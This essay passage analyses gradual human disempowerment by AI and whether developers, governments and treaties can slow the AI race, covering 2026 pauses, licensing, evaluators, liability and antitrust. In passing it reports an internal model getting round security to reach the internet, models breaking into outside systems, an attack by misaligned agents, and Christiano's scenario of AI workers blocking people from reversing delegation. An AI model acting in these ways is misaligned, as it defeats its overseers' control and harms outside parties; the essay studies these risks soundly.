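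The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could themselves. The essay also asks why society could not deal with the problems as they emerge. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the usual remedies weaken together. People would normally use the state to restrain companies, but companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying and changing public opinion, as tobacco companies once did with theirs.

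The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios too passive because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

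He is probably right that there would be conflict, but it doesn't follow that people would win. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of where influence comes from. If so, resistance has its best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on people. Christiano explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) why it might fail later: once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the decision.

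### Could these scenarios be proved wrong?

Parts of these scenarios fit almost any outcome, so they explain little. Growing poverty would fit the theory, and Kulveit and colleagues can argue that growing prosperity may hide a loss of relative power. They also include a model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so good wages today would not count against their theory. Christiano's scenario has the same problem because he expects that there may be no clear turning point.

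Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a further 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with 40 of those 50 percentage points falling between 2030 and 2040. The forecast has dates, but by the time anyone could check it, it might be too late to act on the result.

Earlier tests are possible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how much democratic procedures still influence policy. If their proposed mechanism is right, the first places to stop depending on workers' taxes will also become less responsive to citizens. If several regions stopped depending on those taxes but kept their civil liberties and public services for ten or twenty years, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Researchers would have to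 choose the regions and measures in advance, because otherwise supporters could always say that the decline had not started yet.

### Restraint by one company, or by all of them

In a hypothetical industry, companies that keep people in charge of important decisions produce half the output, and companies that automate those decisions produce the other half. If the first group grows by 2 per cent a year and the second by 10 per cent, the first group's share of output will fall to 18 per cent after 20 years and to less than 5 per cent after 40. By then the companies with people in charge will matter much less, even though none of them has failed and each has more than doubled in size.

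The one-actor test therefore gives a clear "no", because if even half an industry can't preserve people's influence by being careful, a single company can't either. Christiano expects the same of states, which would fall behind economically and militarily if they slowed down alone. Kulveit and colleagues add that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least influence.

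The result depends heavily on how much human control slows growth. If it slowed growth only from 10 to 9.9 per cent a year, the careful half would still have 49 per cent of the output after 40 years. Christiano thinks aligned AI could keep the slowdown very small, because a company can invest as efficiently as its rivals and still ask its owners what to do with the proceeds. Critch expects the slowdown to be large at the start, when companies that ignore everything except growth can quickly overtake the rest. Nobody has measured the slowdown for highly automated companies, and a good measurement would resolve more of the dispute than another scenario would.

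The result of the all-actors test depends on what each actor is careful about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than any single one. If every company tested its systems thoroughly, and every system did what its operator wanted, Christiano's crime figures would be less of a problem. The treasury would still depend less on its citizens each year, and two countries with excellent sensors could still frighten each other into firing first. A hospital that checks its billing software for errors has no reason to ask how the software affects the bargaining power of clerks across the country.

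If all the actors kept people in charge of important decisions, the risk would fall a great deal and none would fall behind the others. But each would have a reason to stop, because the first company to drop human control would grow faster than the rest.

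## Can developers or governments remove the pressure?

In 2026 several AI developers slowed down or held back a model, although each stood to gain by continuing while its rivals waited. Their leaders asked for rules requiring every developer to do the same. These decisions are evidence that competitive pressure is not always strong enough to force a developer to continue.

### A promise that depended on rivals

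Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

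A reader, Roger Dearnaley, put rough numbers on this reasoning in the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 per cent if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning the race, the overall chance is 70 per cent if it stays in and 60 per cent if it leaves, so it should stay. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both chances by ten points, the overall chance is 60 per cent whether it stays or leaves. Any developer that thinks itself more careful than the rest can make the same argument for staying, and if they all think so, none of them will leave.

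### What the developers stopped

OpenAI stopped work mainly after something had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. In September an internal model got round security measures and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

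In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They did not say how long the pause lasted or how large that cost was. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

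Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In the summer, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after learning that its models had broken into outside systems.

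On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for part of the delay.

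Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the wait to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. However, Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better.

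### The calls to slow down together

In July about 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. The letter said every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing progress if that became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

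Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that progress had sped up since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he argued that current models give researchers plenty to study.

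He proposed three steps. Developers would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and companies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that whoever wins AI wins.

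Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, so it doesn't protect a slower company from a faster one.

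The essays of 30 November disagree about who should enforce restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. Altman and Brockman propose shared standards under which a company must show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

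OpenAI would set its thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If a model typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity is easy to compute but hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces. Pachocki acknowledged this difficulty and said that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as reasoning step by step. A company could therefore stay below a threshold while its model became much more capable.

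### Was restraint possible all along?

None of these delays visibly ruined the developer that chose it. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and still completed the largest stock market listing on record in November. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay, but this is weak evidence. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", as Tech Trenches notes.

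This record is evidence that competition did not cause every lapse in 2026. If OpenAI could stop some of its training for two weeks in August, competition did not prevent it from stopping one security test in June.

But the delays may have been short because rivals kept going. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer three months ahead that waits six weeks uses up half its lead. That fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the size of a leader's head start limits how safe it can be. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". That uncertainty gives a developer good reason to keep its pauses short.

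Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Gaining that time would take about 9 to 17 six-week delays. In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company now makes a year's progress in six months, a six-week delay stretches this to seven and a half months, which is still much faster than before.

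So developers could evidently wait for weeks, or for a few months with a single model. Nobody has tested whether one could stop for a year. Neither company has published how many customers, employees and investors it lost by pausing, so we can't tell how close either came to its limit. Outsiders can't even confirm when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

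### A race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also push developers towards safety, which he calls a race to the top. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. A day or so after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI publicly matched the commitment.

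The method works best for practices that rivals can adopt cheaply. Hiring an evaluator costs little compared with a six-month delay, and no company has yet matched a rival's delay to attract recruits. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei bases the strategy on the belief that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and that good choices can make them very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but objects that Amodei doesn't explain why a careful one could build superintelligence safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out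 in time. Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about automated research.

### Would the leaders write the rules for themselves?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that Amodei and his colleagues at Anthropic were sincerely concerned, and that the dispute was a real disagreement about the technology. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied instead that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are already wary of the industry.

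Sincere people can still propose rules that happen to suit them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford to comply with Amodei's plan, so the plan would protect them from newcomers. Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill that leaked in October, and UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including its effect on state laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but concludes that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't design the remedy.

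The effect on newcomers depends on the rule. An audit that costs $20 million would be a small expense for Anthropic but might bankrupt a start-up. A waiting period that applies only to models more advanced than any already in use would mainly delay the leaders, because it wouldn't cover models that are still catching up. Legislators could exempt small developers from the audit until their models reached a dangerous level of capability. That would address much of the concern about newcomers, though it wouldn't stop large companies from influencing where regulators set that level.

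### Licences and audits

A licensing requirement takes away the reward for skipping precautions. If no company may train or release a powerful model until it passes an inspection, a company that rushes its own tests doesn't get to market any sooner. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed auditors to test the most capable models and to have the power to block a dangerous release.

Rules about testing may not slow the race, as Gan's model showed, so the speed limit matters more. Amodei proposes that every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait. If a developer trained such a model every three months, a 90-day wait would leave its capability researchers working with the previous generation almost all the time. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, they would be without the newest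 model about 15 per cent of the time. The limit would be weaker if a company could describe capability research as safety research, and Anthropic currently decides for itself which is which.

Aviation shows that an industry may want regulation. In the early 1920s, almost anyone in the United States could build an aircraft and sell rides in it. Manufacturers and operators asked for federal rules because they thought the public would not fly until it trusted them, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. Regulation still lagged behind the danger. In 1958, Congress created the agency that became the FAA, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. The 737 MAX showed that an inspector that leaves the analysis to the company may approve whatever the company submits.

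AI developers do not yet need a licence of this kind. According to Business Standard's summary of existing laws, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. None of these laws limits how quickly models may improve. thezvi doubts that written risk assessments will restrain a company that wants to evade them, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use.

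The US government has nevertheless shown that it can stop a release. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that it delayed the full rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It had published few rules, so developers could not know in advance what would satisfy it. A licence would at least set a standard that companies could plan for.

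Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei now says a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". Legislators are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

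### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer, with an office, a badge and a company laptop, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. They can let a developer see that its rivals are being cautious too, though they don't reduce what it gives up by being cautious itself. An evaluator who could confirm that a rival had stopped a training run would remove some of the secrecy that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator at Anthropic could also have confirmed when the company first planned to start pretraining.

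Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. They often find problems, but the banks don't always fix them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. AI evaluators have less power than bank supervisors because no law lets them order a company to do anything. They can only report what they find, and the developer may control what they publish.

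Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, but thezvi says that, to protect trade secrets, the companies are not giving them the full access that employees have. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR, which reports taking no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A public agency could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could dismiss one for an unwelcome report. Even then, evaluators would struggle to follow thousands of agents at once, as *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) stresses.

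### Making developers pay for harm

Developers in Gan's model ignore the danger they create for others. Liability makes a developer pay for the damage it does to other people. If courts could make it pay in full, it would have to consider all the danger it creates, and a rival that cut corners would risk a large bill.

Liability works for harms that a company can afford. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It therefore has reason to take into account only a fiftieth of the expected damage, and even less if the catastrophe would also destroy the courts. Nuclear power had a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress capped the industry's liability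 and promised public money above what the insurers would pay. This allowed the industry to continue, but the companies did not bear the whole risk.

Competition can also weaken the legal standard of care. If courts asked only whether a developer had been as careful as its rivals, a race could lower the standard for all of them. American judges have refused to rely on that comparison alone. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugboat companies supplied radios. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for skipping an inexpensive test, even if the whole industry skipped it.

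Ordinary negligence and product liability law already covers American developers, although courts have had little chance to apply it to autonomous agents. Amodei would keep that law and add regulation, and he says that obeying an AI statute should not protect a company from lawsuits. Trump also points to liability, but as a reason not to slow development. In the European Union, a revised directive that makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. People injured by a faulty system could win compensation under it, but suing a developer after a catastrophe might be impossible.

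### Permission to cooperate

Companies that agree to sell less or to delay new products may break antitrust law. An exemption could let developers agree to wait, so that none of them would fall behind by waiting. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They may have different actions in mind, since sharing safety test results is much less likely to be illegal than agreeing not to train a new model before a set date.

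The United States has allowed cooperation of this sort before. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protect the participants from antitrust claims. It did so in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. But rivals can also cooperate against safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. The carmakers, like AI developers, had been competing to bring out new technology, but in their case the technology protected the public.

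US antitrust law contains no general exemption for agreements to slow AI development. An exemption would have to specify what companies may agree on, require a government official to attend their meetings, and expire after a fixed time. If Congress itself limited the pace of development, companies would not need an exemption, because obeying a law is not conspiring. The limit would also bind developers that refuse to join an agreement.

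### Agreements between countries

Nothing Congress passes would bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts American companies 6 to 12 months ahead of them at most. If the lead is nine months, and American companies slow to two-thirds of their former speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the lead would disappear after 27 months. By then the American companies would have made 18 months' worth of progress, so they would have gained nine extra months, the same as their original lead. Slowing down more would use up the lead sooner without gaining any more time. On these assumptions, the United States could not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for without either falling behind or getting China to slow down too.

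The assumptions may be too pessimistic. Following other developers' advances is easier than making new ones, and thezvi doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further if American ones stopped. Amodei also wants to tighten export controls on advanced chips, which would slow Chinese companies without their consent.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful precedent for a global limit on a profitable technology. It has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls, such as the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out lost markets and supplies. From 1990 richer members also paid poorer ones to switch. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they expected to sell the substitutes. Scientists could detect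 cheating by measuring the atmosphere, and in 2019 they traced a rise in one banned chemical largely to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

An AI agreement could copy the restrictions on trade. A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, and governments could supply them only to countries that accepted inspections. Current American export controls don't work this way, because China cannot get the chips by agreeing to slow down. The other conditions are harder to meet. Slower AI cannot replace faster AI the way a new refrigerant replaces an old one, and a country that cheated might gain military power as well as money. No instrument can detect a secret training run from the air. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would need access to its software to know whether it was training a new model or serving customers.

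Arms control is a less encouraging comparison. In June 2026, according to Scientific American, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main treaty on these missiles in 1987. It abolished the whole class and let each side inspect the other's sites, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already proposed an international inspector for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an agreed limit on how much the most capable AI could improve each year.

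Amodei thinks governments might soon agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects it to be harder to get rivals to test models before release, and harder still to get them to limit self-improvement. So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The agreement doesn't limit what their developers may build or let either country inspect the other's data centres. Chinese state media had dismissed Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Trump has said he will not slow American companies down.
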